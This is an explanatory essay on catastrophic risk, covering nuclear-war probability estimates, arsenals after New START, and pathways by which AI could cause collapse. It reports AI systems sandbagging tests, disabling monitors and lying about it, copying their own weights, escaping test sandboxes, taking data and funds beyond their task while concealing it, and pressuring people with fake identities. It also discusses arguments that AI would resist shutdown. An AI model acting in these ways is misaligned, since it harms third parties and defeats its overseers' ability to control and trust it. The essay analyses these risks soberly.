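A collapse in the bombed countries seems very likely after a full-scale war, and it could spread. Rivers and colleagues warn that power grids, transport and communications might fail across the world once the damage passed some threshold. Neither famine model includes such failures. Bostrom and Baum disagreed about whether the survivors would rebuild, and the food models do not help to answer that question because they cover only ten or fifteen years.

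### The record since 1945

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. At least two rivals have had such weapons since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. If the chance of a nuclear war was p in each of those 77 years, the chance of avoiding one was (1 − p)<sup>77</sup>. This is 93 per cent if p is 0.1 per cent, 46 per cent if p is 1 per cent and 10 per cent if p is 3 per cent.

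The record therefore makes an annual risk of 3 per cent look doubtful, but it barely helps us choose between 0.1 and 1 per cent. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, points out that even an annual risk of 0.1 per cent accumulates. Over a century, it gives about a 10 per cent chance of war, while an annual risk of 1 per cent gives 63 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year. In the 1980s, two hostile blocs held nearly all of the world's more than 70,000 warheads. Today there are far fewer warheads, but nine countries have them. Peace between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1985 is weak evidence about the risk of war between India and Pakistan now.

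### Near misses

A second method breaks the risk into steps:

annual risk = dangerous crises per year × chance that a crisis leads to nuclear war

President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would end in war at one in three or higher. If such a crisis occurs once in 80 years, a one-in-three chance makes the annual risk of war about 0.4 per cent. If that figure was ten times too high, the annual risk is about 0.04 per cent. We cannot check his guess against any other crisis.

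Accounts of individual incidents can be just as hard to check. In the notes to their interview with Ord, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) repeat an American airman's claim about a false alarm in 1962. He said a lieutenant refused to stop preparing his missile for launch, and that two airmen received orders to run through a tunnel and shoot him if he persisted. If this happened, the world was in great danger, but it is one man's account of a secret site.

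The events of 1983 are better documented. On 26 September, Soviet satellites signalled that five American missiles were in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more and reported a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had apparently triggered the warning. Six weeks later, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft on alert. Historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack.

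Petrov's decision can be seen as luck or as a safeguard that worked. He could not launch anything himself, so his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and order a response. Suppose there are ten serious false alarms in 80 years, and three people must each make a mistake before one leads to war. If each has a 1 in 10 chance of doing so and their mistakes are independent, the annual risk is about 0.01 per cent. If a shared fear means that all three always make the mistake together, it is about 1.25 per cent. We cannot tell from a list of near misses which assumption is closer to the truth, and governments have probably kept some incidents secret.

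These incidents may also have made later ones less dangerous. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had such trouble exchanging messages in 1962 that their governments set up a direct link afterwards. Crises that lead to such precautions are a poor guide to how dangerous later crises will be.

### Expert forecasts

Experts can take account of changes that a simple count leaves out, such as a new weapon or a broken treaty. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey on the chance of nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among nuclear experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. Spread evenly over the period, these are annual risks of about 0.25 and 0.05 per cent.

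*Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper about testing leaves for toxins, cites two quantitative models that give full-scale nuclear war a probability of about 1 per cent a year. That is four times the experts' rate and 20 times the superforecasters', even though a full-scale war is a narrower event than one that kills 10 million people.

Forecasters usually improve by learning which of their predictions came true, but they have had no such feedback on nuclear war. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an event with no precedent. Nuclear experts know the subject better, but people who expect a nuclear war may be more likely to make a career of studying it, which could bias expert estimates upward.

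Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. According to Bunn, American agencies estimated in 2022 that there was a 50 per cent chance that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Ukrainian forces did not get that far, so we cannot tell whether the agencies were right.

None of the three methods can rule out an annual risk anywhere from a few hundredths of 1 per cent to about 1 per cent. Even the low end would be serious, given how many people might die.

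### Arsenals after New START

SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and 2,100 to 2,200 were on missiles on high alert. Russia and the United States own about 83 per cent of the stockpiled warheads. China has around 620 and is adding warheads faster than any other country.

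The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) put the usable stockpile about 130 warheads higher than a year earlier, partly because they revised their figures for Russia. They expect new warheads to soon outnumber those being dismantled.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections had stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. The treaty's end therefore changed less in practice than it might have, but it removed the legal limits,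 and Kristensen and Korda can no longer check their estimates against official treaty data.

Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump did not accept the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China. American officials met Russian officials in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet Chinese officials the next day, but China's ambassador had ruled out three-way negotiations, as Fakti.bg (2026) reports, citing Reuters. In May, a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, became the third in a row to end without an agreed document.

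More warheads do not necessarily make war more likely, because governments may build them to deter it. But they raise the possible death toll, and less information makes it easier to misjudge an opponent. Fighting between nuclear powers is a more direct danger. In May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles. Bunn calls the conflict the first large-scale exchange of air, missile and drone attacks between nuclear-armed states. Both governments took steps to keep it from escalating further, which is some evidence that deterrence worked, but the attacks also show how much such a conflict can escalate.

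Diplomacy picked up in the autumn of 2026, with little result. On 19 October, Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, at a summit in China the following month. The next day, the Kremlin called the lack of a treaty "extremely dangerous", according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) describes reported discussions about restricting AI in nuclear arsenals. But on 20 November, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds yet for early disarmament talks among the three countries.

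## How could AI set off a collapse?

No AI system has brought down a country, let alone civilisation. AI-triggered collapse is a conjecture, and people who take it seriously argue from ways it could happen and from evidence about some of the steps.

Bostrom briefly described one such mechanism in 2002. The makers of the first superintelligence might mistakenly turn a minor goal into its supreme goal, and it would then pursue that goal even if this meant killing everyone, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". He did not explain how the machine would gain control of factories or weapons, or why nobody could switch it off.

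Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, summarises two general claims that Bostrom added later. The orthogonality thesis holds that a machine of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a highly capable machine would not necessarily have good aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different goals would benefit from some of the same means, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. A machine that makes paperclips would make fewer if people turned it off, so an effective plan might include stopping them. Both claims are about what a very capable planner would do if someone built it and gave it enough freedom to act.

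More recent accounts give more detail about the steps in between, and some do not involve superintelligence. They describe four main pathways: people lose control of capable AI systems, failures or attacks spread through essential networks, AI misleads leaders in a nuclear crisis, or people gradually lose their influence over the economy and the state.

### Losing control of capable systems

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely difficult or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need to be able to defeat human oversight, tend to use their abilities harmfully, and have enough access to computers, money or infrastructure to do damage.

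The problem might begin in training, because developers cannot measure everything they want and often reward something easier to measure. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators but no better at answering correctly. A system can also learn the wrong behavior from its training examples. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

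For an error like this to cause a collapse, several more things would have to happen:

1. Tests fail to reveal the problem before the developer releases the system.
2. Companies or governments give the system access to important networks.
3. The system conceals its actions or copies itself to computers that its owners do not control.
4. It keeps running when people try to shut it down.
5. It damages or blocks services that many countries need, and people cannot restore them for a long time.

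Researchers have seen early forms of some of these steps in the laboratory. Some models scored lower than usual on tests of ability when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to new servers. These results show that such behaviour is possible, but the researchers created the opportunity for it, and an instruction such as "at all costs" encourages it.

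People could interrupt the process at any step. Developers can limit a system's permissions and monitor it with other software, and cloud companies can cut off its computing power. The UK AI Security Institute tested two models in 2025 and found that the models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

But an AI system with fewer permissions can do less useful work, so competing companies have a reason to grant more. And Bengio and colleagues warn that penalising a model during training for evading oversight can teach it to avoid detection rather than to stop.

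### Failures that spread between networks

A power failure can shut down telephone masts and payment systems, which makes it harder for engineers to coordinate repairs and buy fuel. The average number of further failures that each failure causes is similar to R0 in an epidemic. If each failure causes 0.8 others on average, one fault leads to an average of five failures, including the first. If each causes 0.95, the average total is 20, and above 1 the failures can spread through most of the network.

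AI agents built on the same underlying model may fail in the same way at the same time, so a backup that uses the same model as the main system offers little protection. Agents can also pass errors to one another before anyone notices. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence of such failures in systems already in use.

Even without AI, software faults have led to failures across large networks. In August 2003, a fault in alarm software kept operators in Ohio from noticing failing power lines, and a blackout spread to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights around the world. Most services returned within days, because engineers knew what had failed and the rest of the economy could support the repairs.

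A collapse would require failures across much of the world that lasted until backup fuel, clean water and food deliveries ran out. An accident seems unlikely to cause failures that widespread and lasting. A persistent attacker would be more dangerous, because it could strike again during repairs and target the people and equipment needed for them.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, that tested how American officials might respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, AI controlled robots and drones as well as water and power supplies. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. Many thought that current capabilities were inadequate, and that an effective response might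 be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely.

The exercise began with the attack already under way, so it can't be used to estimate how likely one is, but it does show the value of preparation. Participants wanted faster ways to analyse an attack, stronger infrastructure and a response plan written in advance. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also calls for emergency protocols. Manual controls and separate networks could stop a cascade even if nobody yet knew its cause. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast.

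### Bad advice in a nuclear crisis

An AI system could help start a nuclear war without controlling any missiles. Suppose a country uses AI to interpret satellite and radar data, and the system misidentifies something harmless as an attack. A second system predicts that the country would lose most of its weapons if it waited. Leaders have only minutes to decide, so they trust both systems and prepare to launch. Their opponent detects the preparations and prepares to launch too.

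Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* lists automated miscalculation as one way AI could cause unintended escalation. AI could also undermine nuclear deterrence even if it worked well. If better analysis of sensor data let one country find another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second country might fear losing them in a surprise attack and become quicker to launch.

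A more accurate warning system is not necessarily a safer one, as a simple calculation shows:

annual risk = false alarms per year × chance that leaders act on one

An AI warning system could make false alarms rarer and still raise the risk that leaders act on one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one serious false alarm every ten years and leaders would act on 1 in 1,000. The annual risk of acting on a false alarm is then 1 in 10,000. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, but leaders came to trust the system so much that they would act on 1 in 50, the annual risk would rise to 1 in 5,000. The problem is real because there have been hardly any nuclear attacks from which a system could learn to recognize one.

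In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rejected a missile warning partly because he thought a first strike would involve far more than five missiles. An officer who sees only an AI system's conclusion may not see the details that would raise doubts. Independent sensors, direct links between governments and more time to decide would make false alarms easier to catch. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement doesn't rule out using AI to produce the information behind that decision.

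If a war did follow, it would lead to the burning cities, soot and failed harvests already described for nuclear winter. Researchers therefore understand the later stages of this pathway better than those of any other AI pathway. They know much less about how it might start, because governments keep their command systems secret.

### Gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without any sudden attack or coordinated action by AI systems. On this view, economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. Employers need workers, businesses need customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could replace people in most of these roles, much of the pressure to serve them would disappear.

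The process would begin with ordinary business decisions. AI systems can work without rest, and copying a trained system is far cheaper than training another employee. Companies that kept people in charge might lose business to those that did not. Workers and employers who expected this would invest less in human skills, which would speed up the shift to AI. American workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, but that share could eventually fall towards zero.

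Rising wages would not prove that workers were safe. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first because people become more productive at the tasks left to them, then collapse before machines have taken over the last of those tasks.

As wages shrank, governments would collect more of their revenue from AI businesses and have less reason to listen to citizens. Governments that rely on oil revenue are a partial comparison. They need little tax from their people, and many are autocratic, though Norway is a clear exception. AI businesses could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make these changes harder to reverse.

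Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have little say over the future. If human income stayed the same while AI-run activity grew to nine times that amount, people would be no poorer, but their share of the economy would be only a tenth. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford necessities, because AI businesses would outbid them for land, energy and materials.

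The first outcome could be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, but it would not be a collapse, because technology and production would be flourishing. The second would be closer to one, because many people could die and human institutions could fail, though the machines might keep running a rich economy.

This pathway is possible only if AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people and governments let most people lose their share of the proceeds. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and people who cannot afford to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in that sequence, from managing AI's place in society and meeting people's needs. Possible measures include taxes on AI profits, shared ownership and legal limits on automation,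 but voters would have to secure them while they still had influence. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a plausible, concrete plan for preventing this.

Labour market evidence so far gives only weak support to this account. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on overall employment, according to Bengio and colleagues, while other research found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the scenarios described by Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment might interrupt that progress, since customers would have less to spend and angry voters could demand restrictions.

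### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two paths to an AI catastrophe. In a decisive catastrophe, an extremely capable system causes human extinction or permanent ruin in one abrupt event. Bostrom's superintelligence is an example, and Ord likewise describes existential catastrophe as a single decisive moment. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society over time until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

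Her example is an imagined world in 2040 where automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. False images and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and constant surveillance has weakened trust in governments. None of these problems would end civilisation alone, but each makes the others harder to solve.

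Such a threshold could arise because repairs take time. Suppose a power company needs 20 days to repair the damage from each cyberattack. If attacks come every 30 days, it recovers each time. If they come every 15 days, it falls further behind with each attack, even though none is worse than the last, and after a year it has a backlog of about 120 days' work.

Kasirzadeh thinks this view could bring together people who worry about extinction and people who study present harms such as surveillance and misinformation, two groups that often argue. If she is right, monitoring only the few most powerful systems is not enough. But she does not say how to find the critical thresholds, so the hypothesis is hard to test. Small harms can also make a society stronger if they lead to better laws and repairs.

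### Could AI cause human extinction?

The RAND team led by Michael Vermeer looked only at extinction, and asked whether an AI system could cause it, not whether it would try. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The team considered engineered pathogens a plausible threat, though AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave people some refuge, perhaps at the poles, but the much more potent greenhouse gases mentioned earlier would not. The mass of these gases needed is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year.

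According to Vermeer, none of these extinctions could happen by accident. An AI system would need four things to cause one, and the attempt would fail if any of them were missing. The right-hand column suggests that a collapse would require less.

| RAND's requirement for extinction | Would a collapse require it? |
|---|---|
| A goal of causing human extinction | No, the harm could be a side effect |
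| Control of the physical systems that create the threat | Partly; misleading the people in control might be enough |
| Ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions | Not if the harm came from an accident or spread quickly |
| Ability to continue without people to support it | No, the system could fail along with everything else |

Vermeer's analysis is therefore more reassuring about extinction than about collapse. The four requirements may also not be independent. A system that could plan well enough to take over a chemical industry might also be good at persuasion and at running its own power supply.

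A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that extinction would be much easier once people had lost control. An AI system in charge could order some people to make weapons and use them against the rest, and it would not need to act quickly. This is a fair objection to treating extinction as a single campaign that people would resist from the start, but it assumes that people have already lost control, which is what most of the debate is about.

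### What can current systems do?

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The length of the tasks agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 2026 models can work on their own for considerably longer. But these measurements mostly use well-defined tasks, and do not show whether an agent could pursue a plan for months while people tried to stop it.

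AI's cyber ability is also uneven. In a competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. Another system finished in the top 3 per cent of a contest for school pupils but solved nothing in a professional one. In November 2025, an AI company reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion, while people made the main decisions.

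Tests can overstate a model's abilities if it saw the answers in training, or understate them if it failed because of a small obstacle that a person could remove. Defenders can use the same AI skills to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them.

In February, Bengio and colleagues knew of no fully automated attack outside the laboratory, but that statement was out of date by August. They also concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated this conclusion in August but cited their report for it, so it was not an independent assessment.

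### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents ran code on dozens of servers and exposed a limited amount of private data. According to OpenAI, the attack did not affect customer data or interrupt services. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected unusual activity.

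Other cases soon came to light. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). We cannot tell from this total how many of the organisations were harmed.

OpenAI's public list has 19 incidents, the latest from 6 October. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes several of them. One model made a purchase from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not provided. Another, whose task required only public information, entered an organisation's internal system, made changes and downloaded 147,451 rows of private data. It did not tell its evaluators about this. Most of the 19 incidents took place in May or June, but OpenAI identified or published them months later.

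Anthropic's models also acted on real people and organisations. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which the model Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a software developer. The model continued even after Anthropic told it that it was dealing with real people. Another Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website, where it ended up as spam.

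These incidents are stronger evidence than the laboratory experiments, because the agents affected real systems and nobody had asked them to go so far. They also show that developers can take months to notice such behavior. But in the published accounts, no essential service failed, and no company permanently lost the ability to shut down its own agents. The agents were mostly trying to complete a task or a test, and there is no sign that any had a lasting plan to gain power.

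Critics told the Associated Press that poor security at the AI companies caused many of the incidents. They may be right, but poor security is also one of the conditions for losing control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested in September that training had rewarded cheating whenever the scoring program failed to detect it. If so, developers could reduce cheating by improving the scoring, but they would need a reliable judge. In the October incident, an AI model that OpenAI had assigned to check results tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own.

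We cannot calculate a rate from the 19 incidents, because we do not know how often companies ran such agents or how many incidents they missed. RAND expects unpredictable AI behaviour to become a permanent part of national and global risk, mostly causing minor mistakes but sometimes physical damage or disruption.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition of a global catastrophe leaves it unclear whether damage on that scale would qualify. It would not necessarily cause a collapse, although losing the internet for several months might do far more harm than his figure implies.

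After failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration in November, the US homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK attributes the failures to a shortage of network capacity, a software bug and the installation of a router. As in RAND's exercise, officials had to respond before they knew the cause, and a false accusation against another country could have been more dangerous than the failures.

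### The sceptics' case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did. Turning a new ability into a useful product takes time, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. They adopt AI particularly slowly where mistakes could kill people, because regulators and customers demand evidence that it is safe.

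On this view, people would have many chances to correct their mistakes before AI controlled anything essential. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would let a system make important decisions if it interpreted instructions as foolishly as the paperclip machine. They also distinguish intelligence from power, because even a very capable system can do only what its access allows. Engineers already know how to limit access, monitor machines and design them to fail safely. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society more resilient, which would help whether a person or an AI system caused the harm.

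This is a good argument against the idea that superintelligence would automatically lead to a takeover, but it is weaker against the risk of attacks, because an AI agent can break into a power company that has never adopted AI. Competition may also make developers less cautious, and the 2026 incidents show that some gave agents more access than they could safely control. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the companies then investigated the incidents and strengthened their controls, as the makers of earlier technologies did after accidents.

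Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, considers any estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe a wild guess but thinks one is much less likely than a nuclear catastrophe, according to Axios. He has long argued that language models do not understand the physical world well enough to reach human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stresses that these models make things up and often fail in unfamiliar situations. If both are right, a system based on today's methods would be poor at carrying out a long, complicated plan against human opposition.

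Later evidence has undercut some sceptical claims. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argued in 2025 that language models were no longer improving as rapidly as in 2022 and 2023. Yet the length of task they could reliably complete more than tripled in about a year, and by late 2026 they had broken into real organisations. LeCun and Marcus could still be right about the limits of the method, even if those limits lie further away than they expected.

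An AI system that loses track of a plan is unlikely to take over the world, but it may give bad advice in a nuclear crisis or disrupt a power grid. The current limits of AI are therefore a better reason to doubt a decisive takeover than to doubt accidents in systems that people already trust.

The record of institutions also supports the sceptics. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies have survived wars, blackouts and decades of computer crime, and they usually learn from them. A series of limited AI accidents could likewise make civilisation safer. But the trial and error that Bostrom describes works only if enough people and institutions survive each error to learn from it, and a catastrophic first accident would leave little chance of that.

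### Why the past offers little guidance

Four years have passed without a collapse since ChatGPT introduced most people to capable language models in November 2022. By the 1-in-10 test applied earlier to natural hazards, this excludes only rates above 2.3 ÷ 4, or about 0.58 a year. That rate is equivalent to a 44 per cent chance of collapse every year, and hardly anyone believes the risk is that high. Even this limit applies only if the risk has stayed the same, but the systems of 2026 have far more ability and access than those of 2022.

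AI has no close historical counterpart, whereas the Black Death is a guide to what a new disease might do and the eruption of Tambora shows how harvests respond to sudden cooling. Human beings probably helped to drive the Neanderthals and other hominins to extinction, so a more capable competitor can displace a less capable one. But people design AI systems, train them and supply their electricity, which gives them many more ways to prevent a disaster than the Neanderthals had. We do not know how well any of these would work against a system more capable than its makers.

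## How likely is each catastrophe, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6 and attributes almost all of that risk to human activity. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6 per cent chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1 per cent. In most such estimates, AI is the most likely of the three hazards to cause extinction and natural pandemics are the least likely, but the order is roughly reversed for disasters that kill a million people. There are no past human extinctions to check these figures against, and estimates from people who have studied the same hazard can differ by a factor of hundreds or even thousands.

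### Ord's table

*The Precipice* contains the fullest set of estimates by any one person, covering the century to 2120. Aird (2020) lists them in a public database alongside many rival estimates.

| Source of risk | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---:|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** |
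| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| **All anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

If the risks were independent, the rows would combine to about 18 per cent, which is consistent with the total. AI accounts for more than half of the total. Two vague categories, "unforeseen" and "other", together add up to a larger risk than engineered pandemics. "Other" includes permanent dystopias, nanotechnology and microbes brought back from other planets.

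Ord explained the AI figure to 80,000 Hours as the product of two judgements:

risk from AI = chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity × chance that humanity then loses control of its future

He put the first at 50 per cent and the second at 20 per cent, which gives 10 per cent. The 50 per cent was in line with surveys of AI experts and the public at the time. To support the 20 per cent, he pointed out that the people trying to give AI human values found the problem extremely hard and were not very hopeful. The 20 per cent is supported by much less evidence, and the total depends heavily on it. Someone who thought the chance of losing control was 2 per cent would put the risk from AI at 1 per cent, which would lower the total for all hazards from about 1 in 6 to about 1 in 10.

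Ord also reached his nuclear figure by multiplying two estimates, a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war over the century and a 2 per cent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. The first is about 0.05 per cent a year, near the low end of the range based on near misses and expert forecasts. The second is harder to explain. Luke Oman, who worked on the 2007 simulation of 150 million tonnes of soot, put the chance that this much soot would kill everyone at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Aird thinks, but is not certain, that Oman meant the chance if such a war happened. On that reading, Ord's 2 per cent is at least 200 times higher. The two estimates do not directly conflict, because Ord also counts a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and future arsenals might be larger. But most of his 2 per cent must then come from outcomes that nobody has modelled.

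Ord asked readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise. He wrote that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which would put the risk from AI between about 3 and 30 per cent. The total assumes that people will recognise the dangers and make serious efforts to reduce them. If they carried on as usual, Ord thought the total would be about twice as high, or 1 in 3.

### What changed by 2024

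In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new numbers. He said that he had rounded his earlier estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had changed by that much. He said climate risk was down, nuclear risk was up, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed.

The estimated climate risk fell for two reasons. Emissions were well below the worst path that scientists had considered, and researchers had narrowed the range of likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. According to Ord, lower emissions made the world safer, while the narrower range only showed that it had already been safer than people feared, which changed the estimate but not the hazard.

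Nuclear risk rose because Russia had invaded Ukraine, New START was due to expire, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for arms reduction work, had withdrawn from the field. Several teams had produced COVID-19 vaccines within a year, when the previous record was about ten years. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and scientists continued research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

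On AI, Ord was somewhat reassured by the shift from game-playing systems to language models, which had absorbed a great deal of human writing about right and wrong and were not inherently agents. He worried more about the new race between the world's largest companies. He expected people to be able to build powerful agents from language models but thought they might choose not to. Companies have since built and released such agents, and the incidents of 2026 involved AI agents, so that part of his reassurance is now weaker.

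### The Oxford survey

In the informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference, participants' median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 from any cause was 19 per cent (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*). The highest figures for single causes were 5 per cent each for superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons. Participants gave all wars together 4 per cent and nuclear wars 1 per cent.

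Sandberg and Bostrom warn that their survey results should be treated with caution. They excluded blank answers, although some people may have left a question blank because they thought the risk was zero. The respondents, who were attending a conference on catastrophes, may also take them more seriously than other experts do.

Judging by history, the median answer on natural pandemics was probably too low. Participants gave a 60 per cent chance that one would kill at least a million people by 2100. The seven influenza pandemics from 1700 to 2000 each killed a share of humanity equal to at least 2 million people in 2008. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in the 92 years to 2100 was 88 per cent. COVID-19, if it had a natural origin, passed a million deaths within the first 12 of those years. Natural pandemics have the best records of these hazards, and the same group may have made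 larger errors, in either direction, about hazards with no record at all.

### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a more careful attempt. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, explained them in writing, discussed them in teams and revised them. They estimated the chances of both "catastrophe", in which more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction", which included any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

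The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for the long-term questions they used "reciprocal scoring", in which forecasters also predicted the other participants' answers and earned higher scores for accurate predictions.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 9 per cent. The gap was widest on AI. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the forecasts with the institute, AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 12 per cent and of extinction at 3 per cent, while superforecasters put them at 2.13 and 0.38 per cent.

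The institute adds that the two groups were closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. According to a reader's comment on its announcement, the experts put the chance of extinction by nuclear war at 0.55 per cent and the superforecasters put it at 0.074 per cent. The experts' extinction figures were therefore seven or eight times the superforecasters' for both hazards, and the gap on nuclear war looks smaller mainly because both groups' figures for it are small.

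Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even with money offered for persuasive arguments.

Differences over how soon advanced AI would arrive accounted for the smaller part of the disagreement. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. Ord's comparable figure is 20 per cent, although he includes outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future.

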